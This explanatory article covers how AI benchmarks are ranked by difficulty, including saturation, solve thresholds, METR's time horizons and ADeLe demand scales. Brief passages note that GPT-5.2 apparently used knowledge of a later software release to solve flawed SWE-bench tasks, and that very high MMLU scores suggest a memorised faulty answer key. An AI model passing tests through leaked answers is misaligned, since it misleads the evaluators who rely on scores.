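# Ordering AI Benchmarks by Difficulty and Predicting Which Tasks Are Solved First

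## What it means for one task to be harder than another for a machine

A difficulty order is a ranking of tasks, or of whole tests, from easiest to hardest for machines. Researchers rank tasks this way to describe what AI systems can do and to predict what they will do next, assuming that machines should solve the easier tasks first. Most of the data come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each question or task in a benchmark is an item, and the score is usually the percentage of items a system gets right.

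MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a well-known case of saturation, the state in which the best systems score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. It consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law, and random guessing earns 25%. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) follows its scores in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. In 2020, when MMLU came out, the best language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) was GPT-3, which scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. AI companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. Since 2024, the leading models had all scored between 88% and 93%, so close together that chance could explain the differences.

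### Saturation and mastery

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems attainable. A benchmark can be saturated in this sense even if machines have not mastered the task. If the top models are indistinguishable at a lower level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may later pull ahead on it.

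Their index of saturation starts from the gap between the best score and the fifth-best. They divide this gap by its standard error, roughly the difference that chance alone would produce, and call the result R. The index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and close to 0 when it is large. When calculating the standard error, they replace the number of items with its square root so that a few very large tests do not dominate the comparison. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a test of 10,000 items, the formula treats it as a test of 100 items, which gives a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, an R of 0.45 and an index of 0.82. With all 10,000 items in the formula, the index would be practically zero.

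By this measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. That count depends heavily on using the square root of the number of items. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band of the index, although the ranking from least to most saturated largely held. The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are, so a benchmark on which five models all scored about 10% would look saturated too. A forecaster has to look at the scores themselves to tell whether machines can do a task.

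### Difficulty for whom, and under what conditions

Difficulty is how unlikely a stated group of solvers is to succeed at a task under stated conditions, so a claim about difficulty that leaves out the solvers or the conditions is incomplete. Long multiplication, for example, is hard for a child and trivial for a pocket calculator. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) gives an early version of this argument. It points out that a difficulty score assigned to the problem alone may not even rank problems correctly, because a higher score need not mean a lower chance of success for every agent. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls difficulty "inherently relative" and dependent on the language model. The order may differ even between weak and strong machines, if the curves relating ability to success on each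 task cross.

Whether a machine solves a task can depend as much on the test conditions as on the machine. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems on which a model may run Python code and use at most 1,000,000 tokens (fragments of words, counting both what it reads and what it writes). The model earns one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. On a separate set of problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, Epoch AI gives each model one try per problem, with a limit of $300 in spending and 72 hours of work. Raising any of these limits may allow a model to solve some problems it had failed.

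When a system fails a task, it can be hard to tell whether it lacks the ability or needs a larger token budget. The programming benchmark MirrorCode is an example. The system must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. In a podcast from Epoch AI, the engineer Tom Adamczewski reports that the best systems had not finished the hardest tasks in runs of up to about a billion tokens. He guessed that more tokens would probably have been enough. If so, how hard those tasks are may depend on how many tokens a system can use.

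### Three rankings of the same tasks

People who argue about which of two tasks is harder for AI often rank tasks differently. They may rank them by how often people fail at them, how often machines fail at them today, or when a machine first succeeded. Ranking by date gives the solve order, the order in which AI systems first reached a stated score on the tasks.

An invented example with five tasks keeps the rankings apart. The numbers in brackets are ranks, with 1 for the easiest or the earliest.

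| Task | People who succeed | Machine attempts that succeed today | First machine success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a smudged note | 98% (1) | 90% (3) | 2012 (2) |
| Rebook a trip | 95% (2) | 55% (5) | 2023 (4) |
| Total 500 receipts | 80% (3) | 99% (1) | 1962 (1) |
| Translate a contract | 40% (4) | 97% (2) | 2017 (3) |
| Prove a theorem | 5% (5) | 70% (4) | 2025 (5) |

Machines now fail most often at rebooking a trip, a task nearly everyone can do. This fits Moravec's paradox, the broad claim that machines do well at what people find hard and badly at what people find easy. Today's success rates also don't show which task a machine did first. A machine rebooked a trip two years before one proved the theorem, but progress on theorems was faster afterwards.

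Kendall's rank correlation measures how closely two such rankings agree. It is the share of task pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones.

Five tasks make ten pairs. The human ranking and the solve order agree on seven of them. For instance, people find the note easier than the trip, and machines managed the note first. They disagree on note and receipts, trip and receipts, and trip and contract, so the correlation is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4. Today's machine ranking agrees with the solve order on eight pairs and disagrees on two, which gives a correlation of 0.6. The human ranking and today's machine ranking agree on five pairs and disagree on five, so their correlation is 0.

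A correlation of 0.4 is weak evidence when the list has only five tasks. Of the 120 possible orders, 29 would match the solve order at least that well, so a random order has a 24% chance of doing so. For a correlation of 0.6, the chance is still about 12%. The same problem affects any test of a difficulty order against a handful of benchmarks.

On real tests, the human and machine rankings agree loosely, and how closely they agree depends on how finely the tasks are divided. Kordi and colleagues took the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. They estimated each item's difficulty from which models got it right, using item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. They then compared these estimates with signs of difficulty for people, such as school grade, experts' ratings and answer length. Most of the correlations (Spearman's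 version, which also runs from −1 to 1) were weak, and some were negative. The strongest, 0.56, was between answer length and difficulty on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty on the same benchmark. Part of the mismatch may arise because grade and length are only indirect measures of how often people fail.

*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) avoids the stand-ins by comparing children's own results with those of models that take in both images and text. Across six kinds of task, what was harder for people tended to be harder for the models. Within a single kind of task, there was only slight agreement. People were relatively better at addition and worse at fractions, and they found it easier to mentally rotate flat shapes, while the models did better with solid ones. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) reports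 a similar result for sentences that mislead the reader partway through. All the models ranked six types of sentence much as people did, but agreement on individual items, by Kendall's measure, was higher for larger models. *HUME* (2025), which covers 19 combinations of task and language, reports a correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance. Rankings of broad kinds of task seem to carry over from people to machines better than rankings of individual items do, though with only six categories, the agreement could partly be due to chance.

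### When a task counts as solved

A solve order requires a solve threshold, the score or success rate at which a task or benchmark counts as solved. The lowest threshold is a single success. This suits an open problem in mathematics, since one correct proof settles it, but it is far too low for a system that changes customers' bookings, which has to work reliably.

These standards can give very different success rates for the same system. If a system succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ. When p is 70% and k is 3, the first figure is 97.3% and the second is 34.3%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success pass@k. They estimate it from a limited number of recorded attempts by calculating the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain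 a success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k describes repeated attempts by the present system and neither predicts nor limits what a system can do after more training.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured both standards on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each. The model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.70% of single attempts. It solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once and 10.93% of them all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard for it, the chance of solving a given task 20 times in a row would have been about two in a million. The tasks must therefore have differed widely in difficulty for the model. It never solved about a tenth of them, and the 78% or so that it solved only some of the time could count as solved or unsolved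 depending on the threshold. Claude Opus 5 dropped less under the strict standard, from 66.50% on single attempts to 47.53% on all 20.

Changing the threshold can also change the order. Suppose that in the invented example a task counts as solved only when 60% of machine attempts succeed. Rebooking a trip, at 55%, is now unsolved, and the theorem moves ahead of it. If the other tasks keep their places, the correlation between the human ranking and the solve order drops from 0.4 to 0.2, even though the machines' success rates are unchanged. The order of real tasks may also shift, because reliability improves at different speeds on different tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that reliability has lagged behind capability, with moderate gains on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, and barely any on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants.

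Common thresholds for counting a whole benchmark as solved are half of the items, the level of human experts, or a score near the maximum. The expert threshold requires a human baseline, and Akhtar and colleagues point out that such baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured. The choice of threshold can change the date by years. By Lee's figures, machines passed 50% on MMLU sometime between 2020 and 2023, but passed 90% only in 2025.

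A threshold of 95% on MMLU would be too high for a model to reach legitimately, because some of the questions are faulty. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of them contain errors. In the virology section, 57% of the questions that the researchers checked had errors, including wrong answers in the key. Lee therefore places the practical ceiling near 93%. A model that scored much higher would probably have memorised the faulty key.

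SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, had a lower ceiling. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, often because the tests rejected correct code. A system that solved every other problem would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning used knowledge of the later software release. Solving a faulty problem may therefore be a sign of leaked answers.

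Faulty items are especially harmful to a difficulty order because they collect at its hard end, where they are easily mistaken for tasks that machines can't yet do. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a 0% success rate over many trials as a warning that the task may be broken before concluding that the model is incapable. Even problems written by experts need this check. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a revision of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

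Because benchmarks are revised, anyone who says one is solved has to name the version. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, with a refined set of 1,000 questions, and removed saturated questions from another of its tests. Removing questions that every leading model answers correctly lowers the scores even though the models have not changed.

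### The question for a forecaster

Current success rates are of little use for ranking tasks that no machine has solved, because the rates are all zero. A forecaster must rank these tasks by something else, such as how long they take people, what they involve, or how well systems have done on similar tasks.

Even experienced designers can misjudge how hard a benchmark will be for machines. Adamczewski meant MirrorCode to be very hard, but machines had saturated many of its early tasks before its release. In the same Epoch AI podcast, his colleague Greg Burnham estimated that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, remained difficult for about two years, even though a new generation of models arrived in that time. The practical question is which estimates of difficulty, available before any machine has solved a task, predict the order in which machines solve tasks.

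## Estimating difficulty from how people perform

People can attempt a task years before any machine succeeds at it, so human performance is a natural source of difficulty estimates. Researchers count how many people succeed, time their attempts, ask experts to rate the difficulty, use competition results, or look up what a client paid for the work.

A measure of difficulty has to meet four conditions to support forecasts. It should be measurable before machines can do the task. It should be interpretable, so that someone who hears of a new task can roughly place it on the scale. AI performance along the scale should follow a stable trend, because a forecast extends that trend. Finally, the measure should be close to sufficient, meaning that other facts about the task add little once a forecaster knows its value. A task's difficulty for machines is then f(x) + ε, where x is the human measure,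 f is the same function for every task and the error ε is small. If one task that takes people two hours is easy for machines and another is very hard, ε is large and human time is not a sufficient measure.

### Success rates, ratings and prices

The most direct measure of difficulty is the share of people who succeed, but estimating it precisely takes many attempts. With four attempts at a task that half of people can do, the standard error is 25 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes 100 attempts. Collecting that many is practical for a one-minute puzzle but rarely for a task that takes a day. As with machines, success rates also can't rank the tasks that nobody completes, or those that everybody does.

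The success rate depends heavily on who attempts the task. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, estimated human times for a mock version of the AIME, a three-hour American mathematics exam with 15 questions. It assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which implies times of roughly 5 to 24 minutes. It then adjusted these times for success rates, because the times of people who succeed understate the difficulty of a task that many fail. For a contestant who gets about 10 questions right, METR put the success rate at 98% on the first question and 10% on the last. Dividing 24 minutes by 10% gives four hours, almost 50 times the adjusted time for the easiest question. The adjustment would be much smaller for the exam's best contestants.

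Asking an expert costs far less than testing people. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had annotators estimate how long each repair would take an engineer who knew the code. In a March 2026 note on its own assumptions, METR compared expert estimates with the times of people who later did the same tasks. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of what METR took to be the true length, and the same share of single timed attempts were within a factor of about three, so an estimate is only a little less accurate than timing one person. But the comparison covers only tasks that somebody completed, and estimates for harder tasks could be less accurate.

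Programming contests provide difficulty ratings with little extra work, because contestants have already attempted the problems. Many use a version of the Elo system from chess, in which a contestant rated R solves a problem rated D with probability 1/(1 + 10^((D − R)/400)). For example, a contestant rated 400 points below a problem has a 1 in 11 chance of solving it. Organisers estimate D from the results. Because the formula accounts for contestants' ability, the estimate depends less on who took part. But the ratings cover only puzzles that suit a contest, and a problem may be rated highly because few contestants know a technique that appeared in a model's training data.

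Security competitions often record the first-solve time, the time until any team solves a problem. This data is also free for the researcher, but it measures only the fastest team, so it falls as more teams enter. If every team starts at once and their times vary as much as those of METR's testers, a problem that typically takes an hour would have a first-solve time of about 18 minutes with ten teams and 8 or 9 minutes with a hundred. Teams may also leave a problem for later, which makes it look harder than it is.

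SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, each with the price the client paid. METR reports that the success of OpenAI's o1 model was not significantly correlated with a job's price range. This surprised METR, because SWE-Lancer seems to require much the same skills as benchmarks on which human time does predict success. Price therefore fails the demand for sufficiency, even though it is recorded before any machine attempts the job and most people have some idea of what a job should cost. Without a relation to success, there is no trend along the price scale to extend. Clients may pay more because a job is urgent or a fault is losing them money, and neither makes the code harder to write. Prices that an expert sets by judging difficulty, like Paul Erdős's prizes for open problems, may predict success better.

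### METR's time horizon

Human completion time has been a better measure of task difficulty than price. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the time people take to complete tasks on which the agent has a predicted 50% chance of success. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one.

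METR hires skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Each task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR excludes the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. This gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

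METR then runs each AI model on every task several times, usually six or eight, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and METR estimates h and β for each model. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. In METR's original data the average slope was about 0.6, so the factor was about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon and this slope would succeed on about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

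The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often mistake it for the length of time an AI can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

The original suite of March 2025 had 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Both changes were mainly due to the new tasks and random variation between runs.

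METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even this larger suite as nearly saturated. None of the suite's tasks takes people more than 30 hours, so it provides little evidence of where the strongest models would start to fail. Since May 2026, METR has warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people much longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks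 they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

### Errors in the human times

Human times are noisy enough to put tasks in the wrong order. Suppose one task truly takes people an hour and another takes two. If a researcher times one person on each, METR's estimate of the noise implies a 26% chance that the shorter task will appear longer. The chance falls to about 10% with four successful attempts at each task, and is about 32% with expert estimates alone. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of its tasks because it lacked valid timings.

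These errors also distort the horizons. Some tasks are at the top of the list because someone overestimated how long they take, which tends to make the best models' 50% horizons too long. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. To judge the effect of the noise, it added more noise to the human times, recorded how the horizon changed and extrapolated backwards. This suggested the true figure could be 25% to 40% lower, although METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

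Failures on very easy tasks can, just as oddly, lengthen a model's estimated horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real failures had made the fitted curve shallower, so it dropped to 50% at a longer task length. METR tried several other curves, which shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. It still regards the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

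The trend is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A possible bias that remains untested is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

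### Tasks that take people equally long

How long a task takes people does not fully determine whether a model can solve it. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If human time were enough to predict success, the model would have had about a 50% chance on each of these tasks, and six runs would all have succeeded on only about one task in 64.

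Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in the results of 26 AI systems. When a system attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. A curve based only on human time would predict about 60%.

Over the whole range, human time still predicts difficulty for machines well. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from both the AI results and its human time, and found that difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. If one task takes people 3 minutes and another takes 25, those times therefore do little to predict which one machines will solve first. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is also much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For tasks longer than those in the suite, difficulty might level off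 again or rise unusually steeply.

Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length have led to a dispute about the 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long because its model doesn't account for these differences. Suppose that a model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length, and that half of the tasks of that length are easier and half are harder, each by 3 on the log-odds scale that the logistic curve uses. The model then succeeds 99% of the time on the easier tasks and 17% on the harder ones, or 58% overall. The average falls because the success rate can rise by at most 20 points on the easier tasks but can fall by up to 80 on the harder ones. At a 50% success rate, the rise and fall are equal, so the average doesn't change.

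METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The critic's model puts it at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random from others of the same length.

METR staff replied in the comments that their method already comes closer to describing a random task. They fit the curve to every attempt at every task, so the hard tasks at each length lower the curve and make it shallower. The critic conceded that METR does not calculate the horizon for an average task, but doubted that its curve fully accounts for the variation. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that treated tasks with estimated human times separately, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. In its March note, METR also found that other reasonable curves lengthen the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

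The critic thinks the published 80% horizons are far too long, but METR's own analyses suggest that they may be too short. Which is right depends on how much of the variation comes from real differences in difficulty and how much from errors in the human times. METR's public data can't be used to separate the two, since they give only an average human time for each task.

### Different domains and messier work

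Human times are even harder to compare across domains. In 2025, METR found 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and programming. On benchmarks in which the model operates a computer or a website, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A computer task that takes a person a minute or two was about as hard for the models as a programming task that takes an hour or two. The horizons in both groups were doubling at similar rates, with computer use about two years behind. Ranking all these tasks by human time would have led to predictions that models would master computer use far too early.

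In a few domains, the length of a task hardly affects whether a model succeeds. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A video's length is a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer, because a viewer can skip to the relevant part. But when METR used only the length of the relevant passages on another benchmark, it still found little or no relation between length and GPT-4o-mini's success. A question about a long video may need no more steps of reasoning than one about a short video.

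Tasks of equal length can also differ in difficulty because some are messier. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic check at the end, whereas much paid work involves other people and has no such check. METR reports that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole rather than by an automatic check. If most of the two-hour tasks in a suite are clean, the resulting time horizon will overstate how well agents do on messy two-hour tasks.

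The November 2026 update addresses this by including work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America reports that none of the designs was useful to METR's staff. However, METR's overall rating of performance on such tasks has risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

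Companies' data from their own work also suggest a large gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizons come from converting an index of benchmark scores into METR's units, so the conversion may account for part of the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. This finding doesn't depend on such a conversion.

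### Long tasks and people who use AI

Timing people is becoming impractical just as AI systems are starto complete longer tasks. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled labour and produce one data point, and failed attempts add more hours. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the 1.1 suite that take eight hours or more.

Few people will now do days of programming without AI, even for pay. METR had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers declined to take part, and others withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up. If the same happened in a timing study, the remaining tasks would be the ones where AI helps least, and the remaining participants might not be typical. Researchers could not obtain human times for MirrorCode, the benchmark of rebuilding existing programs.

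One way around the problem is to have language models guess the human times, as in *WeirdML Time Horizons*. Another is to let the testers use AI. According to the same post, METR already allowed this on RE-Bench, its set of machine-learning research tasks. AI help makes people faster, which shortens the measured task times, so a model of the same ability gets a shorter horizon.

Times measured this way also depend on which AI people use. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to try to speed up a program for training an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight.

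Difficulty can also be measured by the total cost of human and AI labour instead of by time. If a programmer who earns $100 an hour spends three hours on a task and uses $60 worth of AI, the task costs $360. Testers can then work as they normally do, several people can share a long task, and an expert's hour counts for more than a beginner's. This makes cost easier to measure than unaided time, and it is simple to interpret. But the cost of a task changes as AI gets cheaper and people hand more of the work to it. Keeping a separate set of tasks for each period partly solves this, because 2026 costs are then compared only with other 2026 costs.

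It is unknown whether combined cost is sufficient, and the failure of price on SWE-Lancer is a reason for caution. Using combined cost to predict the solve order may also be circular, because a task may be cheap when AI already does most of it, and the cost then partly reflects what AI can do today. Where AI doesn't help, combined cost is just human time multiplied by a wage.

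## Estimating difficulty from the task itself

A benchmark designer may need to know how hard a task is before any person or machine has tried it. The only evidence is then the task itself: its wording, the files that come with it and perhaps a reference solution. To find out which features go with failure, researchers can study tasks that AI systems have already attempted. They then assume that the same relation holds for the new task. This assumption is less safe the more the new task differs from the old ones.

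### Demand scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that uses 18 scales to rate what a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven scales cover general capabilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding what other people think, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have already appeared online or in a textbook. A separate number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

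Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and its top level is 5 or above. For most areas of knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues follow a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer a question at level l. Nearly everyone should manage level 1, and about one person in a thousand level 4. These proportions are estimates, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) aims to tie the levels to people's recorded success rates on tests, which a language model helps adjust to the world's population.

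GPT-4o assigns the levels one scale at a time. It receives a description of the scale, three sample tasks for each level and the question, then reasons step by step and gives a whole number from 0 to 5. A puzzle about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other minds. Zhou and colleagues obtained 289,944 ratings this way, covering 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the paper's authors also rated a sample by hand. On an index of agreement for which 0.7 counts as good, GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against their consensus, and they averaged 0.83 among themselves before discussing their differences. This agreement shows only that the descriptions are clear, and whether the levels capture what is hard for machines depends on how well they predict success.

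A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it would answer half of the questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues find it by fitting a logistic curve to the system's success rate at each level, using only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. On the natural sciences scale, for example, Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of such questions correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its score to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would stay the same.

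The 18 abilities together form the system's ability profile. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2.

For more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, for each AI system. It uses a question's 19 numbers to estimate the system's chance of answering correctly. They judge the estimates by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

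The AUC, averaged across 15 language models with more weight on the more accurate ones, was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks missing from the training data, and 0.75 for benchmarks missing from it. A Llama model that Zhou and colleagues had trained to predict success directly from the question's text also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.69 on new benchmarks. Describing questions in general terms therefore seems to help most when the questions are unfamiliar.

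The drop on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The figure for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that their set contains too few very hard questions. The larger drop for reasoning models is a problem for forecasters, who care most about how the strongest models will do on new tests.

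### After the first version

*Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88, which is not a share of correct predictions and applies to new questions from familiar tasks. For unfamiliar tasks, the ADeLe Team reports an AUC of 0.85 for GPT-4o. The team also argues that human time predicts success better when combined with the other scales than it does alone, which fits the wide differences among tasks of equal length in METR's data.

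*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* follows 21 language models over time and finds roughly linear growth in nearly every group of abilities. The best models now have abilities above 5 in every group, but these values are extrapolations because the question set, still at version 1.0, has no questions rated above 5.

The same post describes a flaw in how the profiles are calculated. For example, a model with an ability of 6 in mathematics and 1 in natural science will probably fail a question at level 4 for mathematics and level 3 for natural science, because it lacks the science. But the failure counts against its mathematics, and the calculation for science leaves the question out because the question's mathematical demand is higher.

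All the questions are also text-only. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) notes that they under-represent long-term planning and tool use, where current systems appear weakest and differ most from one another.

### Predicting which coding tasks agents will solve

Software tasks come with more material than exam questions do. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) use the problem statement, the code repository, the tests and the reference solution to predict whether a coding agent will succeed. One language model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Another rates the task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires.

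Ge and colleagues first use item response theory to estimate the difficulty of tasks that agents have already attempted. They then fit a linear formula that predicts these difficulties from the tasks' features. For a new task, the formula estimates its difficulty, and the gap between that difficulty and an agent's ability determines the predicted chance of success. They calculate an agent's ability by adding a score for its language model to a score for its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools. This lets them combine benchmarks that tested different agents.

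The table compares their AUCs with a baseline and an upper limit. The baseline ignores the task and uses the agent's average success rate or, for a new benchmark, the language model's average. The upper limit comes from a model fitted to all the results, including those it predicts.

| What was new | Baseline | Task features | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
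| Tasks in SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks in GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| All of GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

On the two entirely new benchmarks, the 15 ratings did slightly better without the embedding, at 0.696 and 0.743. Ge and colleagues call such predictions a coarse first estimate.

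Even that may be generous, because an AUC that pools different agents can be high when the difficulty estimates are worthless. Strong agents produce most of the successes and weak agents most of the failures, so knowing the agent is enough to tell many successes from failures. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) demonstrates this with 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. Giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced 0.806, although this method cannot rank tasks within a benchmark. The figures from Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem because each random forest covers only one model.

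Krsteski and Meyer therefore compare the predicted and actual rankings within each benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.40 when the training data included similar tasks and 0.23 on a benchmark left out of the training data. In a related test, the method picked the harder of two tasks about 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on new ones, compared with 50% by chance. *Messier* (2026) likewise reports that task descriptions add little once the benchmark is known, though they help more with ranking tasks within a benchmark.

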